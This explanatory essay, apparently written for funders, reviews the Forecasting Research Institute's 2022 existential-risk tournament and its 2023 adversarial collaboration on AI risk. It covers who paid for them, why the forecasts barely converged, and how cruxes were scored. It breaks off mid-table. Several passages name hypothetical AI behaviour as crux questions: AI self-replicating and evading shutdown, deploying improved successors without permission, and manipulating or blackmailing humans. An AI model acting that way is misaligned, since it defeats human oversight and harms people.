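# Should funders keep paying for forecasting exercises between AI risk skeptics and concerned experts?

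## What these exercises are and what funders must decide

Forecasting exercises on AI risk bring together people who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be. Some participants see a serious chance that AI will destroy humanity this century, while others put the chance close to zero. Over weeks or months, they estimate probabilities, debate their reasoning, and look for questions whose answers might narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the two main projects of this kind. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gathered 169 superforecasters and experts to discuss a range of threats to humanity, including AI. A collaboration with 22 participants followed in April and May 2023 and dealt only with AI.

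Philanthropists paid for both the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration, and a funder now has to decide whether to pay for more. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side of the tournament materially moved the other, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share good arguments, and the 2023 collaboration did little better. The spending failed if it was meant to get the two camps to agree, but the funders' own records suggest that they were mostly paying for something else. Those records are therefore worth examining before anyone calls the money wasted.

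### The basic terms

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments. One example is Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who helped design the 2022 tournament. People dispute how far skill at short-term forecasting carries over to questions about the year 2100.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event, or sometimes a quantity, assuming that another event has happened. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for forecasting projects from FRI's main known funder, gives the example that if a government introduces a carbon tax of a certain size, emissions will reach a certain level. The funder likes conditional forecasts because they bear more directly on decisions. Most people can't act on the news that a candidate's chance of winning an election has risen from 45% to 60%, even if the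 election matters a great deal.

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger disputed question. One crux from 2023 was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Conditional forecasts distinguish a crux from a question that only sounds important. Participants estimate how likely a catastrophe is if the answer turns out to be yes, and again if it turns out to be no. The question is a crux for someone whose estimates are 30% and 5%, but not for someone who estimates 20% in both cases.

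An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree agree in advance on what evidence would move each side, then work together. The 2023 project is an example, though most of its work was finding such evidence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and over video calls. They also proposed cruxes, questions whose answers could change their forecasts, most of which would resolve by 2030.

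FRI recruited its skeptics from people who gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 less than a 1% chance. For the concerned group, it chose people it expected to put the chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. The word "skeptic" can mislead, since many of the skeptics found even their own low estimates worryingly high.

"Existential catastrophe" also had a narrow meaning in the 2023 collaboration. It covered human extinction and a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The organizers defined such a collapse as either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a population below 1 million, beginning before 2100 and lasting continuously for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live under the control of machines would not count, at least if world output stayed above that threshold.

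An ordinary forecasting tournament repeatedly scores people against what happens, until the good forecasters stand out. Shortly before their own tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this format suits existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it. These exercises use persuasion, written explanations and the search for cruxes to try to get something useful out of forecasters anyway.

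### What the funders paid for

Funding for this line of work predates FRI. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made an early grant of $500,000 to Tetlock for his forecasting research after learning that he was seeking funds for two new projects, one of them on adversarial collaboration. In October 2021 it gave another $275,000 so that his team could plan a possible large-scale tournament, according to its *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* (2021).

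Other funders paid for the 2022 tournament. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on humanity's long-run prospects, approved a grant for it in mid-2021. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), the fund's report on that round of grants, lists a request for $572,000, of which the fund paid $200,000 and another donor paid the remaining $372,000. The Musk Foundation also supported the tournament and may be that donor, though the report does not name the donor.

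Under the plan that the fund saw, subject experts would choose 10 long-run questions about existential risk and 20 short-run questions to serve as early warnings. The experts and superforecasters would forecast all 30. Mixed teams of experts and superforecasters would then write the most persuasive case they could for the superforecasters' median answers, and they would be paid more the further they moved the experts on the opposing team. After one to three years, the organizers would resolve the short-run questions and check whether the tournament had made participants' beliefs about them more accurate.

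So the tournament was designed to encourage persuasion, but Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant, gave a different reason for funding it. She wanted estimates of existential risk that outsiders would find more credible than the best ones then available, which she guessed were those in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. She thought their credibility would come from the people running the tournament, especially Tetlock. By that standard, a tournament can still succeed when no participants change their minds, if outsiders take its estimates seriously.

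Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for the tournament but later awarded FRI a $75,000 prize for the write-up, according to Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The stated reason was that the results were "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview." Here too, the funder valued results that went against its own beliefs. People still disagree about whether they changed any of its grants.

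Rosenberg and colleagues name Open Philanthropy as the funder of the 2023 collaboration. The grant that fits this description gave FRI $150,000 for a project to bring together forecasters who disagree about the size of the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy said at the time that the goal was to identify the main views and arguments behind the participants' forecasts and disagreements. It did not list agreement as an aim. Open Philanthropy also helped choose one of the two sides, which deserves a funder's attention. Its staff and others in the effective altruism movement referred the experts who made up the concerned camp.

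The large sums went to FRI as an institute. In December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants which, after an update in June 2023, came to $6,305,675 over three years. They funded projects to advance the science of forecasting, including a new forecasting platform and tests of different forecasting techniques. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records two more grants, made in February 2025 and worth $10,080,000 over three years. These support research on the methodological problems of forecasting existential risk, applied work on estimating such risks, and a search for early warning signals. Open Philanthropy says a separate grant of $1,071,000 over two years pays for a panel of AI experts who forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. Smaller grants include $60,000 to analyze the accuracy of past forecasts and $100,000 to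 test how well language models forecast (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark*).

Together with the prize, these awards to FRI total about $17.8 million. The $150,000 grant for the 2023 collaboration is less than 1% of that. Most of the money paid for other work, so $17.8 million is the wrong figure to weigh against the failure of 22 people to agree. The project may have cost more than $150,000, though, because staff paid from the larger grants could well have worked on it. The 2025 grants also cover research close enough to these exercises that some of the money may go to new ones. Open Philanthropy does not break the sum down.

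FRI's three years of funding from February 2025 run to early 2028, so it is not about to close if a funder rejects one proposal this winter. The funder is deciding whether to pay for an extra exercise, or what form the next renewal should take.

### The closure of the Forecasting Fund

In the winter of 2025–26, Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund held an open call for proposals, with plans to give out around $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. The call closed on February 7, 2026, and on February 25 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the fund down. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but it expected to fund fewer projects than it had originally announced. The call was for AI tools that forecast or help people reason well, so the cut did not directly affect exercises between skeptics and concerned experts.

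The fund became inactive on March 30, 2026. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, and names one, Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure. It might reflect disappointment with forecasting or just an effort to simplify budgets, so it is weak evidence for or against the value of these exercises.

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing too. Its parent organization, EA Funds, is launching a Transformative AI Fund that will concentrate on technical AI safety and AI governance but also support forecasting and other fields. Both grantmakers that backed the early work have thus moved forecasting into a broader AI budget. Coefficient Giving also invites proposals for technical safety research through its Navigating Transformative AI fund. New forecasting exercises will presumably have to compete with that research for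 money, which they did not have to do when forecasting had its own fund.

### What a further grant could buy, and the alternatives

Funders should not pay for another exercise expecting it to bring the two camps to agreement, though agreement would be welcome. The case for another grant depends on the value of the exercises' three by-products.

The first product of these exercises is a clearer set of cruxes. The 2023 collaboration produced a list of disputed questions, ranked by how much their answers would change people's minds. Such a list is mainly useful to someone who will look for the answers.

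The exercises also create track records, because participants put their names to near-term forecasts that can later be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* notes that most of its 2023 questions will resolve in 2030, when it will be clearer which camp made better short-run forecasts. A camp that is right about AI in 2030 could still be wrong about 2100, and the paper leaves open how much short-run accuracy should count.

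The exercises also produce public estimates that journalists, officials and other funders can cite as evidence of what informed people think. Bergal hoped to buy such estimates in 2021. Their value depends on who uses them and whether they are better than the numbers that would circulate otherwise.

A funder also has to ask what else the money could do. Alexander Berger describes the usual rule in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). An additional dollar should do roughly as much good in one fund as in any other, and if it doesn't, money should move. Under this rule, even a valuable exercise should be funded only if it does more good than the next best use of the money.

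The simplest alternative is to stop paying for new exercises. A funder who does this can still set aside a little money to score the old forecasts in 2030, which has to happen before the track records are useful. A funder could also pay for another round with the same sort of participants and questions, on the theory that AI has changed so much since 2023 that the same exercise would now turn out differently.

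Renewing on new terms would mean changing the exercise or what the grant pays for. FRI has suggested that future collaborations might use fewer people, chosen because they work well together, and give them teams of researchers to help. It has also suggested that participants might spend more time on the project and meet in person. These changes would make the conversation more intense, but a funder might prefer to make it more useful, for example by asking for forecasts about the effects of particular policies.

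A funder who hedges across worldviews stops trying to find out who is right and splits the budget between rival worldviews, so that some of the money does good whichever one is true. Coefficient Giving already does something similar within its AI program, where Berger describes spreading bets across work that seems good in many different futures. That hedge is narrower than one between a world in which AI catastrophe is a real prospect and a world in which it is a distraction.

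The last option is to pay for research directly. If the dispute depends partly on whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, a funder can pay people to test for that instead of paying others to forecast the results. There is plenty of research to fund. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, and Berger writes that funding and talent are now the field's main bottlenecks.

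## What the two main projects did and why the sides stayed apart

### The 2022 tournament and its critics

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants estimated the risks to humanity from nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI, and answered dozens of related questions about the nearer future. About half of them were superforecasters. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who studied existential risk at think tanks.

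Participants deliberated in four stages over four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a summary of the AI questions, the organizers offered incentives for accurate forecasts and for written rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can yet score the questions that run to 2100, so for those the organizers had participants estimate one another's forecasts and could check those estimates immediately.

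The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For the broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every extinction risk in the tournament, including nuclear war and pathogens, but the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups were often close on short-term AI progress. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

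Four months of paid argument did little to narrow the gap between these numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that this held even for the most active participants. The first full write-up, Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), says that participants exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts, and calls their failure to converge the project's most puzzling scientific question.

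Some readers were less puzzled, because they didn't think the tournament had given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. Rosenberg and colleagues quote several of them. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird wrote in a post-mortem of the tournament that team engagement seemed to fall over time, with fewer comments and messages. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had argued poorly for his own view. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think the recent advances were hype, and he had no answer ready for them.

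Laird's point can't be the whole explanation, since the most active participants also kept their views. The other objections were harder to answer from the tournament's data, and FRI designed the 2023 collaboration partly to test them.

### How the 2023 collaboration worked

FRI recruited its 11 skeptics from the tournament. It looked for people who had given low forecasts and good reasons, and who had been pleasant to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, Open Philanthropy's staff suggested names, and FRI also searched for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the field. Several of the people it found also had strong public records in short-run forecasting, which partly addressed McCluskey's complaint about expertise.

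To address Alexander's objection, FRI had the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could make this century the most consequential in history. They also read other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended, and most attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Open Philanthropy.

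Over the project's eight weeks, FRI asked participants for 3 to 10 hours a week and paid them by the hour up to that limit. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in the few times people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other camp. The pair had to summarize each other's views and then look for possible cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

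The participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and they also considered others that AI experts had proposed in a separate FRI project. Every two weeks the staff turned around 11 of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Another round of drafting turned the best of these into four in-depth questions, and participants spent about an hour on each. For every question, they gave a probability and a conditional forecast of existential catastrophe.

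Skeptics spent much more time on the project than concerned participants did. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours, or about ten hours a week, while the median concerned participant worked for 31, nearer the bottom of the range FRI had asked for. Some of the difference comes from the skeptics' extra reading and question sessions, but Rosenberg and colleagues say the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

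The project was a good test of whether skeptics would become more concerned after studying the case for concern. Because of the imbalance, it was a weaker test of the opposite suspicion, also common after the tournament, that AI experts talk mainly to people who agree with them and would become less concerned after enough time with a thoughtful skeptic.

### How far the forecasts moved

Each participant gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, once at the start and once at the end.

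| Group | | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median concerned participant's forecast of the risk was 250 times the median skeptic's at the start and about 170 times at the end. It is doubtful that the skeptics contributed to this small convergence, because their median rose a little but their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another skeptic's forecast rose only because it corrected a typing error in the original.

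In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs, but three of the six gave reasons that had little to do with the skeptics. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, just before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more achievable. Another had come to expect the European Union and the United States to adopt useful regulation. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had decided that an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive, and one gave no reason. So at most a few people seem to have changed their forecasts because of something they heard in the project.

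The ranges in the table show that the two groups were closer than their medians suggest. The most worried skeptic started at 3% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 4%. By the end, these figures were 2% and 2.4%.

Most of the disagreement remains even without the strict definition of existential catastrophe, which a few million survivors could be enough to avoid. FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. These forecasts are much closer in relative terms than the ones for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors does matter to the skeptics.

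FRI went on to consider four explanations for it.

### Poor understanding

In a survey at the end of the project, FRI asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side. It then compared the arguments each camp gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view. If the skeptics had never understood the case for concern, they would have had trouble stating it.

Each side summarized the other's arguments fairly accurately. Skeptics argued that extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Concerned participants gave all three arguments when they summarized the skeptics' position. Skeptics could explain the concerned side's arguments that AI was improving faster than forecasters had predicted, that nobody knew how to make advanced systems reliably share human aims,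 and that competition gives companies reasons to be careless. They could also explain instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the project noticed a gap in the skeptics' list of the concerned group's arguments. It contained nothing like the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. This omission matters because that argument may be near the center of the dispute, as the discussion of worldviews below explains. The skeptics could repeat most of the individual reasons for concern but may still have missed how concerned people put them together.

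Participants' opinions of each other were moderately positive. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics, and three were not. Some people in both camps complained that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or made factual errors. FRI didn't ask directly whether people felt understood.

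Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the body of their report and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because FRI's own staff judged how well the lists matched, and a person can summarize an argument accurately without grasping why others find it persuasive. They concede that a deeper understanding may take longer to reach. Still, the skeptics had taken part in the tournament and then in the reading, question sessions and calls, so it's hard to believe that they disagreed with the concerned group only because no one had explained the argument to them.

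### Different expectations about 2030

The two sides may have expected different events in the next few years but agreed about what those events would mean for AI risk. If so, their forecasts should converge when both assume the same near-term events, and the conditional forecasts make it possible to check this.

The camps expected different answers to the METR question, which asked whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance of a yes, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. But their forecasts of existential catastrophe stay far apart whichever answer is assumed. If evaluators find these abilities, the median skeptic's forecast rises tenfold, to 1%, while the median concerned participant's is 25%. If they don't, the forecasts are 0.10% and about 23%. This was one of the best questions the project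 found for narrowing the gap, but FRI expected its answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair.

So most of the dispute doesn't seem to be about the years to 2030, at least as far as these questions capture them. But the test could understate the role of near-term events. FRI asked about each crux separately, so it didn't measure what people would think if several surprising things happened together. The participants may also have failed to find the best questions. And seven years is a small part of the time to 2100, so it would be odd if those years settled the whole dispute.

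People may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who already fears AI may picture a system holding out against powerful governments and become much more worried, while a skeptic may picture a harmless case that meets the wording only on a technicality and remain unconcerned. They would appear to disagree about what the event would mean, but they might agree if they were picturing the same event.

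### Different expectations about the long run

Both groups expected powerful AI, which FRI defined as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two sides disagreed about what happens afterwards. FRI asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

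The skeptics' reasons for such a long delay were mostly practical. Machines might do nearly all thinking work but still need people for some important tasks that are hard to automate, as had happened with self-driving cars. Physical skill might lag behind intellectual skill, and an AI would need a lot of it to control resources in the world. Training data might run out. Companies and governments might also adopt powerful AI slowly or decide not to. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

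Concerned participants expected AI progress to speed up once AI reached human level, because AI systems could then do AI research faster and more cheaply than people. They also doubted that an AI would need robots, since it could get humans to act for it by paying, tricking or blackmailing them.

The two sides also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics tended to say that only a few of the many possible goals involve getting rid of humanity, and that an AI might be indifferent to people and leave them alone. One skeptic put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would find that high. Concerned participants replied that an indifferent AI would still be dangerous, because in pursuing almost any large goal it could use up the resources people need to live, or remove people as a possible threat.

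The two groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked a broader question. At a participant's suggestion, it surveyed them on whether AI would lead to any of three bad outcomes over the next thousand years: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The median forecasts imply a 40% chance of at least one of these for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, though the two groups saw the danger in different centuries.

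| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned (median) | Skeptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100%, because each figure is a separate median and may come from a different person.)

*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, reported as its main finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within a thousand years. That is a fair reading, and useful for anyone who assumes that skeptics think AI is safe. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

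But the two groups agree less than the 30% and 40% figures suggest, because similar probabilities can cover very different outcomes. The skeptics gave a 7.6% chance of some bad outcome before 2100 and only about 0.1% for existential catastrophe, so nearly all the harm they expected this century was harm humanity would survive. The concerned group gave 35% and 25%, so extinction was a much larger part of what they feared. The skeptics were more pessimistic on one question, giving a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead.

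Even so, timing and goals seem to explain much more of the dispute than anything expected by 2030. Funders will have to wait a long time for the evidence, and if the skeptics are right about the pace of change, much of it won't arrive before the next century.

Participants' answers to a question about economic growth should make people wary of talking about two positions at all. FRI asked how the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said the risk would be higher, eight said it would be lower and four said it would be the same. The concerned group split six to five. Some thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very capable AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

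### Different worldviews

FRI's last explanation is that the camps disagree about how to reason, and that their dispute over AI reflects this. Both accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. Skeptics applied the maxim to the claim that a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years will be gone within decades. Because many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, concerned participants thought it was extraordinary to claim that humans could live safely for long beside something smarter than they are.

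One concerned participant described the contrast as a difference in defaults. If five things must go wrong before humanity dies out, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk of extinction is about 3%. If five things must instead go right for humanity to survive, again at 50% each, the risk is about 97%. The two sides in this example agree on how likely each step is but disagree about which outcome needs the long chain of events. Three skeptics named the long chain needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. The skeptics' summary of the concerned view leaves out the reverse argument, that survival needs a long chain.

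The camps also trusted different people. Each group said it would learn a lot if people like its own members changed their minds by 2030. The median skeptic would not change their own estimate of the risk if leading alignment researchers halved theirs.

This is at best suggestive evidence of a general difference in worldview. Rosenberg and colleagues base it on what participants wrote and said about AI, and they acknowledge that a detailed study was beyond the project's scope. One commenter on FRI's summary noted that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, but that nobody knows whether its members reason that way about other subjects. If they do it only for AI, it might be special pleading. Another commenter argued, more charitably, that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why the future will be different, while people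 who expect continuity can point to the record. On that account, the concerned group used long arguments because its conclusion required them, not because its members shared a taste for theory. FRI has proposed checking whether the same difference appears in other debates, which would help to decide between these explanations.

Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation in the journal version of the tournament's results: participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would get no embarrassing feedback on those. They note that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. The same people also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

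The second finding is more informative because it shows people misjudging something the organizers could check. The first has an innocent explanation, since someone who believes AI will become dangerous in the 2040s will naturally make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. The theory also applies to both camps. A superforecaster who has built a reputation on expecting slow change has something to lose too, though less than someone who has given a career to AI safety.

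### How much the lack of agreement shows

The organizers put carefully chosen people together for eight weeks, paid them and moderated their conversations, and the median forecasts barely changed. This could mean that adversarial collaboration doesn't work, at least on this subject. Another reading, closer to FRI's own, is that the project succeeded in narrowing down why the sides disagree, because it ruled out the most obvious cause.

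There are good reasons to be cautious about the first reading. FRI chose participants because they disagreed. It recruited the skeptics from people who still put the risk below 1% after taking part in the tournament, so anyone the tournament had persuaded was presumably excluded. A project that selects the people most resistant to an argument will tend to find that the argument doesn't persuade them.

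The discussions also gave participants little new evidence. They mostly exchanged arguments, many of which had been in print for years, and hearing an argument again is no reason to change a forecast that already accounts for it. They did learn that intelligent people on the other side still disagreed after weeks of work. That might have changed their forecasts if they had trusted those people's judgment, but they mostly didn't.

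For comparison, in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, though many came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. Scientific adversarial collaborations usually produce new data because the two sides run a study together. The AI project had no such data, so a larger change in beliefs would have been surprising.

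The groups were also small. Each had 11 people, so the median was the sixth-ranked forecast, and a few different recruits could have changed it a good deal. All 22 participants joined the discussions. Without a comparison group that stayed out of them, nobody can say how much the concerned group's forecasts would have fallen anyway in the spring of 2023, when AI policy was suddenly in the news.

The skeptics' failure to raise their estimates much is still some evidence against the case for high risk. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% can rise to 1% or 2% and still be a skeptic. If the case for a 20% risk were overwhelming to any careful reader, 80 hours of careful reading should have changed the skeptics' estimates more. One commenter on FRI's summary said he would have drawn quite a different lesson if the superforecasters had moved even to 1% or 2%. Since they didn't, he saw an extremely strong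 sign that the argument for high risk isn't good enough. That overstates the evidence, because the superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, not on questions about 2100. The concerned participants also heard the skeptics' best arguments and mostly kept their own view.

The diagnostic reading therefore holds up better, if it isn't overstated. The collaboration made it unlikely that these skeptics are skeptical mainly because they don't know the arguments. It didn't rule out a deeper kind of misunderstanding, and it gave the concerned group much less exposure to the other side. It also doesn't show that people like these will stay apart whatever happens. Three of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts within two months because of what governments and the public were doing, one of them by half. More people in the project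 seem to have changed their forecasts because of news than because of arguments.

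## How much a crux would change anyone's mind

If news changes more forecasts than arguments do, a funder might ask which future news would change them most. FRI used two measures to score its 37 possible cruxes, all but one of which would resolve by 2030. Value of information (VOI) is how much the answer to a question is expected to change one person's forecast. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts. The resulting ranked list is the project's most distinctive product, but its quality depends on these measures and the forecasts that went into them.

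### Scoring a question for one person

An event can be a poor crux even if it would change someone's mind completely, because that person may be almost certain it won't happen. VOI therefore takes account of both the size of a change and its likelihood. It starts from a person's uncertainty, which is highest at a forecast of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecast p, the uncertainty is

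H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log (1 − p)

with logarithms in base 10, which reproduce FRI's published figures. VOI is a person's uncertainty now minus the uncertainty they expect to have, on average, once they know the answer. Statisticians call this mutual information.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster named Alice, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens, she will raise her forecast to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to 15.7%, because her forecasts for the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, have to average 20%.

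Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 today. If the event happened, it would rise to 0.2575, because her forecast would move from 20% to 28%, which is closer to an even chance. If the event didn't happen, it would fall to 0.1887. The weighted average of the two is 0.2128, so she expects learning the outcome to reduce her uncertainty by about 0.0045.

That number is hard to interpret on its own, so FRI compares it with the score of the best possible question, whose answer would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That question would remove all 0.2173 of her uncertainty. Her crux scores 2.1% of this, which is its percent of maximum. That would have put it among the concerned group's better cruxes. The percentage is low, even though the crux could take her from 20% to 28%, because most of what she doesn't know about the rest of the century would still be unknown to her in 2030.

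### Why a skeptic can't expect a large change

Someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't also think it likely that they will soon give a much higher one. Suppose they saw a 20% chance that their forecast would be 1% by 2030. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 0.2%, so their forecast should already be at least 0.2%. Someone at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of reaching 1%.

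One skeptic noticed this problem in their own forecast during the project. They had said on a call that events in the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing the forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realized that the forecast must already be too low and raised it tenfold, though it remained far below 0.1%.

This limit makes VOI hard to compare across the camps. A forecast of 0.1% carries an uncertainty of 0.0034, while a forecast of 25% carries 0.244, about 70 times as much. Almost any question will therefore have an absolute VOI close to zero for a skeptic. Expressing VOI as a percentage of its maximum corrects for this, and the skeptics then look no harder to move than the concerned group. When FRI took each person's highest-scoring question, the median score was 9.5% of the maximum for skeptics and 5.3% for concerned participants. Someone with a forecast of 1% would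 score roughly 9.5% on an event with a 20% chance of happening if they would move to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. These scores are probably too high, since the highest of more than 30 rough scores for each person is likely to be an overestimate.

### Scoring a question for two people

The answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their views closer together. FRI calls a question a convergent crux if two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a divergent crux if they should expect to disagree more.

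Rosenberg and colleagues describe a nearly perfect convergent crux. One person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree about extinction almost entirely because they disagree about growth, so they will agree by 2030. This question would score 99% of the maximum VOD.

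No question in the project came close to that. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests in its online summary that this was to be expected, because people who could settle most of a large disagreement with one question would already disagree less. The growth example shows that this isn't always true, since two people can disagree widely because of a single event, but the participants weren't like that pair.

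To calculate VOD, FRI needs one probability for the crux. The two people usually give different ones, so FRI takes the geometric mean of their odds. It measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, by adding up the forecasting accuracy each person would gain by switching to the other's view if the other were right.

### The METR question

The strongest convergent crux was the METR question, about whether AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. To count, the models would have to show all three abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. This was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next best question was the top one for only seven pairs. It was about whether an AI would, without being asked, write software better than itself at writing AI software, and then deploy it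 without permission.

The pair with the median score on the METR question were a skeptic and a concerned participant whom FRI gave the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
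| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

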